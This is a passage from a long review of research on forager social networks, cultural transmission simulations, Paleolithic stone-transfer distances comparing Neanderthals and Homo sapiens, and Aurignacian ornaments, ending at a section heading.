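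Ritual ties predicted 11 of the 13 kinds of contact among the Ache, and all 13 among the Hadza, more strongly than close kinship did. An Ache adult has lifelong obligations to the people who cut their umbilical cord or washed them as a newborn. Hadza with ritual ties had taken part in the same sacred dances and meat meals. Part of the Hadza result may be circular, because people have to be in the same camp to dance together, but the link remained when the researchers allowed for shared camps.

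Over a lifetime, an Ache man could expect to watch 302 other men make tools, and a Hadza man 395. A male chimpanzee meets only about 20 other males, and much of the difference is due to humans' longer lives. Two foragers who reach adulthood together can expect to both be alive for about 27 more years, compared with six for two male chimpanzees. Hill and colleagues put these numbers of contacts into Henrich's model for a skill with an α/β of 5, which has a critical population of about 83. In the model, foragers could maintain and improve such a skill, but chimpanzees would lose it.

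The chimpanzee comparison is of little use for Neanderthals, who may have had contacts well beyond their own bands. Assume that half the people in Wobst's smaller mating network of 175 were adults, and that half of those adults were men. A man who met all the others and lived as long as an Ache man could then watch about 88 men make tools during his life, just enough for the same skill. On this rough calculation, even the minimum network that Neanderthals needed to find partners could have preserved moderately difficult techniques.

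### Radio sensors in forest camps

Andrea Migliano's team had Agta people in the Philippines and BaYaka people in the Congo Basin wear small radio devices that logged who was near whom inside each camp (*Characterization of hunter-gatherer networks and implications for cumulative culture*, 2017). Households consisted mostly of close kin, and a few strong friendships between unrelated people linked the households, so information could cross a camp in a few steps. These friendships were also a better predictor than family ties of which people shared knowledge.

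In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution* (2020), Migliano, Battiston and colleagues extended the method to contacts between Agta camps. For a month, 53 adults in seven forest camps and 37 adults in three coastal camps wore the devices. Each device sent a signal every hour, and any other device within three metres stored it. The forest camps lay within 36 square kilometres, so people could easily walk between them.

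In the forest, 35 percent of all possible pairs came within sensor range of each other at least once, compared with 69 percent on the coast. People had more contact within their own camp. In the forest, the sensors recorded contact between 59 percent of the possible pairs from the same camp and 28 percent of those from different camps. Most of the links between camps joined people who were not close kin. Anthropologists call this arrangement of households within camps, and camps within a wider group, a multilevel society.

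Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, point out that nobody knows how closely physical proximity matches who learns from whom. The best evidence that the two can differ comes from a study of BaYaka plant knowledge, in which people shared knowledge of medicinal plants mainly with spouses and kin but shared other uses of plants much more widely. According to *Knowledge-Sharing Networks in Hunter-Gatherers and the Evolution of Cumulative Culture* (2016), marriage carries medical knowledge between unrelated families, while camps of several families help people exchange information about foraging and social life.

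### The Agta simulation

Migliano and colleagues used the sensor records to simulate how the Agta might invent a complex medicine. Each simulated person starts with the same six plants, worth 10, 10, 8, 8, 6 and 6 points. The program picks one person at random and then a partner, favouring people the sensors had most often recorded near the first. One contributes two ingredients and the other contributes one. Both are more likely to choose ingredients with higher values.

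There are 20 ways to combine three different plants. One combination produces a medicine called A1 and another produces B1, each worth 48 points. A1 is an ingredient of A2, worth 109 points, and A2 is an ingredient of A3, worth 188. B1 leads to B2 and B3 in the same way. The final medicine is worth 358 points and requires A3, B3 and either A2 or B2, so nobody can make it without completing both lines.

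When a pair discovers a medicine, everyone in direct contact with either of them learns it immediately. A round ends when everybody has had a turn, and the simulation stops when a pair finds the final medicine. Migliano and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on each observed network, then repeated it on fully connected networks of the same size, in which everybody is in contact with everybody else. In a third version, a new medicine spread only to contacts who were close kin of the discoverers, as the BaYaka evidence suggested.

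| Who learns about a discovery | Average rounds, forest (53 adults) | Average rounds, coast (37 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 510 | 699 |
| The discoverers' contacts | 177 | 517 |
| Only contacts who are close kin | 61 | 99 |

In the forest, where contacts were sparse, people in the observed network found the final medicine in 65 percent less time than people in the fully connected one. On the coast, where most people were already in contact, the difference was 26 percent.

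The values of the ingredients explain the result. The six original plants are worth 48 points in total, the same as A1, so a person who knows A1 chooses it about half the time. B1 can only be found by mixing three original plants, but a pair who both know A1 will try such a mixture only about once in ten attempts, and a pair who both know all three A medicines will try one in fewer than 1 in 500. In a fully connected network, everybody learns A1 as soon as one pair finds it, and the search for B1 almost stops. In the observed networks, people who have not heard about A1 keep experimenting with the original plants, and some of them find B1.

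Someone then has to combine the two lines. In the forest group, pairs from different camps made 31 percent of the A1 discoveries but 48 percent of the final ones. In the coastal group, their share rose only from 36 to 39 percent. Dividing people among camps also helped when the total number of people was nearly the same. When people shared only with kin, the 37 people in the three coastal camps took 99 rounds, while a single camp of 36 took 169.

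At the end of the simulations, no individual knew all the medicines. Knowledge is spread similarly among real BaYaka. The people in one sample used 32 medicinal plants between them, but none knew all 32. Migliano and Vinicius call this "network memory", meaning a community can hold more knowledge than any one of its members.

The largest gains came from assuming that people shared discoveries only with kin, which the sensors had not recorded. Within single camps, the observed network did not differ significantly from the fully connected one in four of six cases, but sharing only among kin at least halved the time in all six. The assumption is reasonable for medicines but much less plausible for a spear or a hut that anyone in camp can see. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's earlier finding about friendship and shared knowledge.

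Derex and Mesoudi identify a more serious problem, which is that nobody in the simulation forgets anything. Restricting the flow of information therefore preserves different lines of invention without any risk that a small group will lose what it knows. They conclude that the network Migliano and colleagues observed might help or hinder invention, depending on rates of loss that nobody has measured.

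### An experiment with students

The simulation was adapted from an experiment with real people, which Derex and Boyd (2016) reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier and divided them into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time, and earned more money for higher scores. As with the Agta medicines, the ingredients could be developed along two separate lines, and a player needed the third product of both lines to go further.

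In 12 groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every attempt. The other 12 groups had partial connectivity, a network of subgroups with some contact between them. Derex and Boyd divided each into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players could see only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

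None of the fully connected groups reached the third product in both lines. Six reached it in line A and four in line B. Seven of the 12 partially connected groups reached it in both lines, and all seven combined the two products to make something better.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, other players who could see it usually adopted it within two attempts. Everybody then improved the same line, and the other line seemed not worth pursuing because its early products scored less than what they already had. On average, these groups made their best remedy by attempt 35. The pairs progressed more slowly, but different pairs often took different lines, so a visitor could bring something the hosts had not tried. Derex and Boyd compare combining the two lines to real inventions such as the wheelbarrow, which combines a lever with a wheel.

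Five of the partially connected groups failed. In three, all the pairs happened to take the same line, so there was nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs took different lines, but participants learned from a visit that one pair was doing better, and everybody switched to its line before the other had produced anything useful. Contact that comes too early can therefore have the same effect as full contact.

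The experiment made copying very easy, because players could open a record and read exactly how to make an ingredient. Outside the laboratory, a visitor who watches someone shape a harpoon for an afternoon may still be unable to make one. Derex and Boyd expected small, isolated groups outside the laboratory to lose more skills, and thought that the best level of contact would balance those losses against the benefits of variety.

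They also doubted that the effect operates between bands who share a language, because such bands probably meet too often to develop very different technologies. They thought it more likely when peoples with different languages met. In the Agta simulation, however, separate lines survived among families in one small area. The two views could apply to different kinds of knowledge. A family may keep a remedy to itself while living beside others, but different ways of making stone blades probably need more distance and time to develop.

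### When dense networks win

Comparing partial contact with a fully connected network may overstate its benefits. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, object that no human population of any reasonable size is fully connected. They tested six partially connected arrangements, including random links, a grid in which people know only their nearest neighbours, and a multilevel society like that of the Agta. Populations had 64, 144 or 324 members, each with 8 to 30 contacts. Within each comparison, everyone had the same number of contacts and only the pattern of links changed. They ran each version 5,000 times, using a task like the one in the Agta simulation.

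When discoverers told all their contacts at once, fully connected populations were about 65 percent slower to combine the two lines than populations of the same size with random links. But the multilevel arrangement was the slowest of the six in seven out of 11 combinations of population size and number of contacts. When people passed on a discovery to one person at a time, fully connected populations were only 3 percent slower than those with random links, because discoveries spread slowly enough for both lines to develop. Under this rule, the multilevel arrangement was usually the fastest if people had many contacts, and the arrangements hardly differed if they had few.

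Chance mattered more than the choice between the six arrangements. Two runs on the same network could have very different results, depending on whether someone found the second line before the first had spread. Cantor and colleagues therefore conclude that field data would probably be too noisy to show whether a multilevel society was better at inventing than a random network with the same number of links. Larger populations were consistently faster, by about 40 percent.

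Cantor and colleagues also measured how long the final product took to reach most of the population, which Migliano and colleagues had not done. This matters because an invention that stays in one camp does little for the species and may be lost if that camp disappears. The final product spread fastest in fully connected populations. In large populations with one-to-one sharing, the clustered arrangements, including the multilevel one, were typically the first to produce it but the slowest to spread it to the majority.

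Dense networks have an advantage in several other situations. If people improve a tool in small steps without combining it with anything else, developing it separately in different groups doesn't help, and isolation delays the next step. If inventions are rare, even poorly connected groups will all have heard of the first one before anyone makes a second. Learning a difficult skill may take several demonstrations and many attempts, which an occasional visit doesn't allow. People may also want to see several others using an unproven technique before adopting it. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks could be essential for skills that are hard to learn, while sparse networks could be better for simple skills with obvious benefits.

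Being able to jump between solutions can also remove the need for separate groups. In an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people searched a map for the most valuable spot, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to players being able to move to any point on the map at any time. A group that had settled on a poor spot could leave it in one move, whereas a player who has perfected line A has to return to the start of line B and accept low scores for a while.

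In models where skills can be lost, partial contact between groups tends to be better for cumulative culture than isolation or full contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that culture accumulated fastest in moderately fragmented populations. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, rare migration between three populations set off bursts of invention, while each population kept many tools of its own. When migration was a hundred times more frequent, the three behaved much like one large population.

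Whether more contacts help also depends on what researchers count as progress. In the model in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019), people with few contacts had many different skills but were not very good at them. Once the average person had about five contacts, skill rose sharply and variety fell. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Adding links always raised the highest level people reached but reduced the number of different traits they invented. The average payoff was highest with a moderate number of links.

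Records of the board game Go provide some evidence from outside models and laboratories. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that, after the Second World War, styles of play were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and variety declined as these merged into fewer, larger ones. This supports the claim that contact reduces variety, but it does not show that players in small communities were better.

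### From living foragers to people of 40,000 years ago

The Ache, Hadza, Agta and BaYaka live on three continents, and all combine small households with frequent contact between unrelated people. This is a good reason to think the pattern suits mobile foragers in general. Migliano and colleagues go further and propose that multilevel societies existed in Africa from about 320,000 years ago and help explain why Homo sapiens spread around the world.

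These peoples are an imperfect guide to Ice Age foragers. According to Hill and colleagues, the Ache and Hadza were small populations surrounded by hostile neighbours, and neither practised long-distance trade. Foragers with friendlier neighbours might have had wider networks. However, neither people owned land, and foragers who defended territories might have had narrower networks. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022) adds that the cultures of living foragers tend to be very stable. Researchers can observe these foragers' networks but have little chance to see them produce new technology, so they rely on simulations to link the networks to invention.

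Distance also limits how well these groups represent Ice Age Europe. At Binford's maximum density, a band of 25 has about 735 square kilometres, and neighbouring bands are about 27 kilometres apart, close to the spacing of Ache bands. The seven Agta forest camps fitted into an area six kilometres across. At a tenth of that maximum density, neighbouring bands in Ice Age Europe would have been about 86 kilometres apart, too far for the casual visits that the sensors recorded. The Ache are therefore the better guide to densely settled parts of Europe, but none of these peoples is a good guide to the emptiest parts.

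None of the contact studies includes Neanderthals, and the results on partial connectivity make the comparison with them harder. Because moderate separation can help invention, showing that Homo sapiens had more contact is not enough to show that they had an advantage in it. Neanderthals in scattered groups with occasional visitors might have been well placed to combine ideas, even without an elaborate society. Cantor and colleagues found that a plain grid, in which people know only their nearest neighbours, worked about as well as a multilevel society.

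The network hypothesis therefore holds only if Neanderthal groups were so small or so isolated that they lost skills faster than contact could restore them. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) describes a proposal of this kind, in which the well-connected people of the Upper Paleolithic were less likely to lose technologies than the more fragmented populations before them. This version depends on contact helping to preserve skills, which is its clearest benefit in the models.

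Derex and Boyd suggest that the new technology of the Upper Paleolithic arose because groups with different traditions came into more frequent contact. They predict that, of two populations of the same size, the one with more markers of group identity should have more complex technology. To test this, archaeologists need evidence of contact between groups and evidence that the groups remained distinct. Derex and Boyd propose looking for both in stone from distant sources and in personal ornaments.

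## Flint and obsidian: how far stone travelled before and after Homo sapiens arrived in Europe

Archaeologists rely heavily on stone tools to estimate how far people's contacts reached, because the tools survive where wood, hide and most bone have rotted, and because both Neanderthals and Homo sapiens left huge numbers of them. The usual measure is transfer distance, which is how far a material's natural source is from the place where someone discarded it. Many researchers have taken long transfer distances as a sign that Homo sapiens had wider networks than Neanderthals.

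### Tracing a stone to its source

To find out where a piece of flint came from, archaeologists first examine its colour, texture and any remaining outer crust. Under a microscope, they may also find microfossils, the remains of tiny organisms that lived where the rock formed. Slimak and Giraud (2007), in *Circulations sur plusieurs centaines de kilomètres durant le Paléolithique moyen*, used this method at Champ Grand, a Neanderthal site in the Loire valley in central France. Several kinds of flint contained fossils of single-celled sea creatures from the Cretaceous period. Geologists know of no such flint in the neighbouring uplands of the Massif Central, so Slimak and Giraud traced it to the chalk of the Paris Basin, further north.

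Chemical analysis can distinguish stones that look alike. In one common method, a laser vaporises a line about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and a mass spectrometer measures the elements in the vapour. Researchers then compare the result with samples from known outcrops. Obsidian, a volcanic glass, suits this work well because it is rare and its sources are easy to tell apart. Flint is harder to trace because pieces from a single outcrop can vary a great deal.

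Even when archaeologists correctly match a stone to the rock it formed in, they may not know where people picked it up, because rivers carry nodules away from that rock. Delvigne, Langlais and colleagues therefore try to identify both places. At Sainte-Anne I and Baume-Vallée, two Middle Paleolithic sites in the Massif Central, some of the Cretaceous flint that looked imported came from old river deposits in the heart of the massif.

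### Carried by one group or passed between several

A long transfer distance does not prove contact between bands, as Villa and Roebroeks warned. A hunter may have collected the stone on a seasonal journey and kept a tool made from it until it wore out. Neighbouring bands may instead have passed the stone along in a series of gifts, which archaeologists call down-the-line exchange, or somebody may have brought it when they married into a distant group.

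Archaeologists look for clues to whether a group carried stone itself or obtained it by exchange. If a group carried stone on its rounds, some should turn up at other camps in its territory. If the stone passed from band to band, sites along the way should contain some of it, in smaller amounts further from the source. Exchange is also more likely when the stone travelled further than any known foragers cover in a year.

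*Obsidian in the Upper Palaeolithic of Iberia* describes obsidian at La Boja, in southeastern Spain, 125 kilometres from its source. Other Upper Paleolithic sites much closer to the source have yielded none. This pattern counts against the idea that La Boja's inhabitants picked up the obsidian within their ordinary territory, but it doesn't look like the result of a chain of exchange either.

Some stone travelled so far that exchange is the most plausible explanation. *Central Oregon obsidian from a submerged early Holocene archaeological site* reports obsidian from Oregon on the bed of Lake Huron, at a hunting site used soon after the last ice age. The paper suggests that the obsidian passed between many people, although the pieces probably came from somebody resharpening a tool during an ordinary hunt.

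### Middle and Upper Paleolithic distances

Much of the comparison between the Middle and Upper Paleolithic goes back to the archaeologist Jehanne Féblot-Augustins, who reviewed European sourcing studies in *Inter-Regional Studies* (2008) and compared the two periods directly in *Middle and Upper Palaeolithic raw material transfers in western and central Europe* (2009). Her work contributed to the usual picture of the Middle Paleolithic, which Pop, Wilson and Browne (2022) summarise in *Lithic raw material resource management and group mobility*. In this picture, Neanderthals got most of their stone from a fairly small area around each site, and stone from distant sources usually made up a small share of what they left behind. According to Slimak and Giraud, archaeologists had seldom recognised transfers of more than a few tens of kilometres in western Europe.

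Upper Paleolithic stone sometimes travelled much further. The following examples are among the longest transfers listed for the start of the period in *Case-Study* (2014), an archaeology blog post. The post appears to draw on Féblot-Augustins's survey but does not credit her.

| Region | Site and culture | Material | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern central Europe | Neslovice, Szeletian | Obsidian | 360 km |
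| Eastern central Europe | Miškovice, Szeletian | Polish flint | 360 km |
| Eastern central Europe | Určice-Golštýn, Aurignacian | Polish flint | 380 km |
| Eastern central Europe | Nová Dědina I, Aurignacian | Obsidian (10 pieces) | 320 km |
| Western central Europe | Hohlenstein-Stadel, Aurignacian | Baltic flint (a few pieces) | 400 km |
| Western Europe | Tuto de Camalhot and Régismont-le-Haut, Aurignacian | French flint (one piece at each site) | about 300 km |

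These transfers involved very few objects, usually a single finished tool. The evidence for exchange is fairly strong in eastern central Europe, where sites between the source and the destination contain some of the same stone. Stone moved up to 240 kilometres along the upper Danube, but *Case-Study* attributes this to groups travelling.

The Szeletian examples complicate the comparison between the two species. The Szeletian was a central European industry from the time when Homo sapiens was replacing Neanderthals, and Villa and Roebroeks listed its makers as unknown. If Neanderthals made it, they obtained obsidian from 360 kilometres away, and some of the best early evidence for exchange comes from them.

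Over shorter distances, the periods differ most clearly in the amount of stone. In the Auvergne, a hilly part of central France with little good flint, sites from both periods contain flint from 250 to 300 kilometres to the north, but *Case-Study* reports very small quantities in the Middle Paleolithic and large ones in the Upper Paleolithic. Moravia, in today's Czech Republic, shows the same change in flint from beyond the Carpathians. Animal remains from the Auvergne show no sign of winter hunting, so Upper Paleolithic groups may have spent the winter in the north and brought flint back. In that case, the larger quantities would reflect a change in seasonal travel and need not involve contact with other bands. The figures may also need revision, because newer work has so far not confirmed the flint sources proposed in the 1980s for Upper Paleolithic sites in the Massif Central.

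Even in the Aurignacian, most stone travelled only a fairly short distance. *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* groups sites into settled areas and finds that people overwhelmingly used stone sources inside their own area. Stone often moved from one area to another within western Europe and within eastern Europe, but not in the region between the two. The 300-kilometre transfers are therefore exceptions in the Upper Paleolithic too.

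### Long Neanderthal transfers

Champ Grand provides the best evidence that Neanderthals also moved stone over long distances. More than 99 percent of the stone there came from nearby, and the most common flint came from about 15 kilometres away, across the river. The remaining 568 pieces included flint from up to 240 kilometres to the north and from 160 to 180 kilometres to the south. These are straight-line distances, and Slimak and Giraud think the actual routes may have exceeded 400 kilometres.

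The distant flint arrived as finished tools thick enough for their owners to strike more flakes from them when needed. Slimak and Giraud conclude that the Neanderthals did not live in isolated territories, whether they carried the flint or exchanged it. But travellers would want to carry tools that could also supply fresh flakes, so the flint is better evidence of long journeys than of exchange.

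Neanderthals could also be selective about stone close to home. At the Bau de l'Aubesier, a rock shelter in southeastern France, they took most of their flint from 8 to 13 kilometres away, although good flint lay closer. Pop, Wilson and Browne (2022), in *Evaluating landscape knowledge and lithic resource selection*, examined this choice using 350 mapped sources. For slightly more than half of the usable sources that Neanderthals ignored, the easiest route back to the shelter passed or came close to a better one. Pop and colleagues infer that the inhabitants knew a very large area in detail and could judge travel times accurately.

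The same team then simulated a group that moved camp around the region, collecting, using and discarding stone. The results suggest that the sources of the stone at a site are unlikely to reveal the size of a group's home range, except in very unusual circumstances. Tools change hands, break or stay behind at old camps, and the stone at any one site is a mixture from many earlier stops. It is even harder to work out from the stone how many groups were in contact.

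Teeth offer a separate check on where people lived. *Rocks, teeth, and tools* describes strontium in the teeth of Neanderthals from Payre, in the Rhône valley. Children take in this element with their food, and it varies with the local geology. The results suggest that these Neanderthals got their food as children from a local or slightly wider area, which is consistent with the stone at the site. Champ Grand and Payre are both in southeastern or central France, so Neanderthals within one part of Europe may have had very different habits.

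Comparisons within one region are more useful than comparisons across continents, because both species had access to the same rocks. In the Levant, where good flint is almost everywhere, both Neanderthals and Homo sapiens sometimes got some of their stone from distant sources. *Prehistoric Perspectives on “Others” and “Strangers”* gives the example of Amud Cave, where people brought stone from many places between about 68,000 and 55,000 years ago. The only human fossils from the region at that time are Neanderthal.

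### Obsidian in Africa

Toolmakers were carrying stone long before Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens* existed. *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* reports that they moved it up to 13 kilometres in East Africa at least 2.6 million years ago. That is as far as most of the flint at the Bau de l'Aubesier travelled, so we can learn little about social networks from distances of this size.

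Longer transfers appear in the African Middle Stone Age, which roughly corresponds to the Middle Paleolithic in Europe. Moutsiou (2011), in *The Obsidian Evidence for the Scale of Social Life during the Palaeolithic*, compiled all the published obsidian from Paleolithic sites in Africa, Europe and the Near East. According to Carter, she classed obsidian from within 10 kilometres as local and from beyond 200 kilometres as exotic. Moutsiou found that people who used obsidian tended to get it from far away, and argued that they did so to keep up ties with distant groups. In her view, such networks began to develop gradually in East Africa by the Middle Stone Age at the latest.

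If she is right, Homo sapiens already had long-distance ties before reaching Europe, which would support the network hypothesis. But the African evidence also shows that long-distance transport began before the Upper Paleolithic, and Villa and Roebroeks found similar distances among Neanderthals from the same period.

Geology and climate also affect how far stone travels. People who live near good flint have little reason to bring it from farther away, and a group that follows herds across open country will pass more outcrops than one that stays in a sheltered valley. Duke (2004), in *Planning, memory and mobility in the European Palaeolithic*, found that transfer distances in Europe varied with the local environment and that this relationship differed between places and periods. Duke therefore warned against treating longer distances as evidence of better planning ability.

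### From distance to network size

Pearce and Moutsiou (2014), in *Using obsidian transfer distances to explore social network maintenance*, tried to allow for the environment. Recent foragers live in nested groups, which range from the family up to a tribe of about 1,500 people who share a language. For each kind of environment, Pearce and Moutsiou compared the area these groups cover with the greatest distance that obsidian had travelled. They took the group that matched most closely as the largest whose members could have stayed in contact.

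| Population | Greatest obsidian distance | Pearce and Moutsiou's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens in tropical and subtropical Africa | about 200 km | A full tribe |
| Homo sapiens in subarctic environments | about 400 km | A full tribe, spread over more land |
| Neanderthals | 300 km | A tribe, but a substantially smaller one |

Obsidian travelled further among Neanderthals than among Homo sapiens in Africa. Pearce and Moutsiou do not conclude from this that Neanderthals had larger networks, because a tribe, like one of Wobst's mating networks, has to cover more ground where people live further apart.

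The comparison between Neanderthals and northern Homo sapiens also depends on population density. If a network's area grows with the square of its reach, a network reaching 300 kilometres covers 56 percent of the area of one reaching 400. At equal density, a Neanderthal tribe would have had about 840 members, compared with 1,500 for a Homo sapiens tribe. At half the density, it would have had about 420, close to the upper end of Wobst's range for a mating network. The two tribes would have been the same size if Neanderthals lived at 1.8 times the density of Homo sapiens.

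Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of how this might have affected their skills. If everyone in each tribe learned from everyone else, a fall from 1,500 to 840 people would lower the change in skill per generation by 0.58β. That would tip a skill into decline only if the larger tribe could barely sustain it, so most skills that the larger tribe could keep would also survive in the smaller one.

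A maximum is also unreliable, because it depends on one find and tends to rise as archaeologists discover more. If Neanderthals made the Szeletian tools at Neslovice, their maximum would rise from 300 to 360 kilometres and, at the same population density, their estimated tribe would grow from 840 to about 1,200 people. Pearce and Moutsiou's study is valuable because it compares the two species in similar environments, but a difference of 100 kilometres is weak evidence that one species knew more people than the other.

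### Did large networks require a different brain?

People in a tribe spread over hundreds of kilometres have to keep track of friends they may not see for months, including where they are and whether they can still be relied on. Pearce, in *Neanderthals and Homo sapiens*, suggests that Homo sapiens was better at this than Neanderthals because its upper parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, were larger. These areas help people to picture things that are not in front of them.

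On this view, each person could manage more distant relationships, so the advantage of Homo sapiens would be partly individual, unlike in the usual form of the network hypothesis.

Pearce's preferred version still begins with social life. Larger networks gave growing children more relationships to handle, and their brains developed in response. Pearce cites an experiment in which macaques that lived with more companions developed more grey matter in areas involved in social thinking. A Neanderthal who grew up among Homo sapiens might therefore have acquired the same ability. But Pearce notes that the skulls of the two species differed in shape soon after birth, which suggests that at least some of the difference was inherited.

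The evidence that Neanderthals had smaller groups is not secure enough to support this argument. Pearce gives an average of 37 people for recent forager bands and estimates up to about 30 for Neanderthal bands. Each larger layer of society has about three times as many people as the one below, so a gap of seven people in the band grows to 189 in the tribe. A Homo sapiens tribe would then have about five extra bands to turn to for help. But Pearce's figures also show that Neanderthal camps most often held 12 to 14 people, and that recent forager bands have a median of 14 when they are most dispersed. If those are the right figures to compare, the groups were nearly the same size, and the tribes would differ little too.

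The link to the parietal lobes is also indirect. These lobes help with attention, navigation and handling objects, so they may have grown for reasons unrelated to distant friends. The macaque experiment found changes in other areas, the temporal and prefrontal cortex. Pearce's idea is possible, but we cannot test it using the distances stone travelled, because either a better memory for absent friends or a greater need for them could produce the same network.

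### French stone at Peña Capón

The longest confirmed transfer of a stone tool in Paleolithic Europe was from France to Peña Capón, a rock shelter in central Spain, during the Solutrean. In *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe*, published in January 2026, Marta Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues examined 1,041 stone artefacts from the site. Most of the stone came from places within a return journey of a day or two. Smaller amounts came from the Duero and Ebro basins, about nine and ten days away.

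The researchers noticed an unfinished spear point made of a mottled brown stone. They knew of no source for this stone in Spain or Portugal, but it closely resembled a jasper-like rock from the western edge of the Massif Central in France. So they analysed 18 similar-looking artefacts with a laser and compared them with 135 rock samples from Spain and France. The amounts of boron, aluminium, silicon and rubidium clearly distinguished the rocks of the two areas.

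At least four artefacts matched the French rock. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues also count a fifth as French, although it fell outside the main cluster in some tests. The nearest matching outcrop is 620 kilometres from the shelter by the easiest route, and another possible source is 672 kilometres away. Walking to the farther source and back would take about 36 days.

The researchers make a good case that no single group carried this stone as part of its ordinary life. In one layer, the sources of all the stone enclose about 89,000 square kilometres, whereas the Baffinland Inuit, among the most mobile foragers on record, might cover 25,000 in a year. The French rock was not the best toolmaking stone at the site. Nobody had used the unfinished point to cut or hunt, but it had traces of wear from being carried. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues think people exchanged such objects to maintain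 distant friendships, which could also protect them in bad years. In their reconstruction, stone from the further source would have passed through at least six neighbouring regional groups.

There is less evidence for how long this contact lasted. Only three of the French pieces come from dated layers: the unfinished point, a small flake and a fragment of a worked flake. Each comes from a different layer, and the layers span about 1,400 years, from 25,300 to 23,900 years ago. People may have kept up the same connection for more than 50 generations, or French stone may have reached the site three times, centuries apart. If there was a lasting chain of exchange, sites between France and central Spain should contain the same stone, with more of it nearer the source. Archaeologists know of too few sites along the route to test this properly.

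However long the contact lasted, it came too late to help explain directly why Neanderthals disappeared. Some Neanderthals may have survived in southern Iberia until 36,000 years ago, but the oldest piece of French stone at Peña Capón is more than 10,000 years younger than that.

### Finding only what one looks for

Archaeologists usually compare artefacts with rocks from around the site and from neighbouring regions, and seldom work with specialists from further away, so they can overlook a distant source because they have no samples from it. At Peña Capón, some of the French pieces looked so different from the known French rock that, without chemical analysis, the researchers would probably have assigned them to a Spanish source or left them unidentified. They tested these pieces against French rock only because they had already recognised the spear point. Without it, they might have missed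 the longest known transfer in Paleolithic Europe.

Incomplete sampling can also make distances look too long. *Human occupation of the Afroalpine Bale Mountains* compares obsidian from highland Ethiopia with known volcanoes. For many pieces, the closest statistical matches were 170 to 270 kilometres away. These matches were poor enough that most of the obsidian probably came from volcanoes nobody has sampled, which could be nearer to the site or further away.

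It is hard to say how much this affects the contrast between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens. Researchers who expect Neanderthals to have stayed close to home may be less likely to check distant sources, and so could miss long transfers like those at Champ Grand. Those came to light only because Slimak and Giraud studied the small fraction of flint that did not match the local rock. A fairer comparison would test late Neanderthal and Aurignacian tools from the same region against the same distant sources, and measure how much stone came from each source as well as how far the furthest piece travelled.

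## Aurignacian beads and shells as evidence of regional groups

Stone from a distant source can show how far people travelled or traded, but not whether the people at either end thought of themselves as different groups. Archaeologists look for evidence of group identity in personal ornaments, mainly beads and pendants. The Aurignacian is the first European culture that left enough ornaments to compare across the continent.

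### Why beads might identify a group

A bead only has to hang from a string or a garment, so its maker can choose almost any material and form, whereas a scraper's function limits its shape. People also wear beads where others will see them. Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2011), in *L'émergence du corps paré*, count at least fourteen social functions of ornaments in traditional societies. Ornaments can show a person's age or rank, ward off illness or serve as money. Among the Kalabari of Nigeria, losing certain pieces can lead to expulsion from the family and clan. Many anthropologists have also found that ornaments strengthen a people's sense of unity and set them apart from neighbours, who may speak a different language.

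Aurignacian people were selective about what they wore. In *Early and Archaic Aurignacian Personal Ornaments from Isturitz Cave*, White and Normand compared ornaments with food remains at Castanet and Brassempouy in southwestern France. Most of the animal bones at both sites came from reindeer, horses and wild cattle or bison, but none of the early Aurignacian tooth ornaments were made from these animals' teeth.

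The range of functions also makes beads hard to interpret. Ornaments travel further than any other objects in traditional societies, often as gifts, so a bead may end up with people whose identity it doesn't mark. Vanhaeren and d'Errico think that gifts and ornaments that mark identity leave different patterns. The oldest African beads came in very few types, such as one kind of small shell and later ostrich eggshell, which would suit objects made for exchange. Upper Paleolithic people in Europe and Asia wore dozens or even hundreds of types, enough variety to show who somebody was. This is plausible, but one bead could do both, since people may wear a gift from an ally because everyone can see where it came from.

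### Shells, teeth and ivory

d'Errico, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate analyses of Aurignacian and Gravettian personal ornaments support cultural continuity*, list 148 types of ornament from 98 Aurignacian sites in Europe. Of these, 67 are shells, 26 are teeth and 55 are objects that people carved entirely from ivory, bone, antler, stone or another material. The most widespread are the canine teeth of red deer and foxes, followed by tusk shells, which are natural tubes. An average site has seven types.

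Some ornaments took a lot of work. At Isturitz, a cave in the western Pyrenees, people ground down the root of a tooth, scraped the place where the hole would go, and then drilled from both sides by twisting a tool back and forth.

Marine shells found far inland are the closest equivalent to flint from a distant source, and *The Origins of Fashion* treats Mediterranean shells found there as evidence of contact between groups. d'Errico and colleagues identified a cluster of 15 sites with many types of ornament, mostly shells. Most of these shells belong to species that lived either on both the Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts or only on the Mediterranean. Some of the sites are in the Dordogne, about 250 kilometres from today's Mediterranean coast, so any exclusively Mediterranean shell that reached the Dordogne had travelled about as far as the flint that Neanderthals brought to Champ Grand.

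However, a shell found inland may be a fossil from inland rock rather than a shell from an Ice Age beach, and the two can look much alike. D'Errico and colleagues warn that people far from the coast probably used fossils of tusk shells and of a rounded clam called *Glycymeris*. Chemical tests can sometimes distinguish fossils from beach shells. Vanhaeren and d'Errico describe a child buried at La Madeleine, in the Dordogne, about 12,000 years ago with more than 1,300 tusk shells. Strontium in the shells indicated that they came from Atlantic beaches, even though fossil deposits rich in tusk shells were closer. As with flint, though, one traveller may have carried such shells the whole way.

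### From 157 bead types to a map of peoples

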